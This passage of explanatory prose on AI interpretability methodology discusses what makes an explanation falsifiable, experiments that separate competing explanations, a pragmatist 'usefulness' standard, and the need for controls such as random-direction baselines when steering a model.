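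To reject an explanation, the explanation must also have ruled out the result beforehand. A claim that a head is "involved" in choosing names is compatible with almost any ablation result. The most decisive experiments are those where two explanations predict different results, such as forcing A to 1 in the logic-gate example. Both predictions rest on the same intervention, score and input, so a fault in one of these is less likely to favour one explanation over the other.

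### Explanations that only need to be useful

A pragmatist would object that these standards demand too much. On this view, an explanation need only help people predict or control a network, so two incompatible explanations can both be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" also favours a pragmatic view, and exempts exploratory work from its standards because such work is meant to find hypotheses, not test them.

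A test of usefulness still needs controls. If a dictionary entry helps to steer a model, the experimenter should check whether a random direction works equally well. An explanation that is useful for one purpose can also fail at another. In the logic-gate example, the circuit with only A reproduces the network's output, so it could be used as a smaller network. But it wouldn't help someone switch the behaviour off, because B would keep the output the same after A was disabled.
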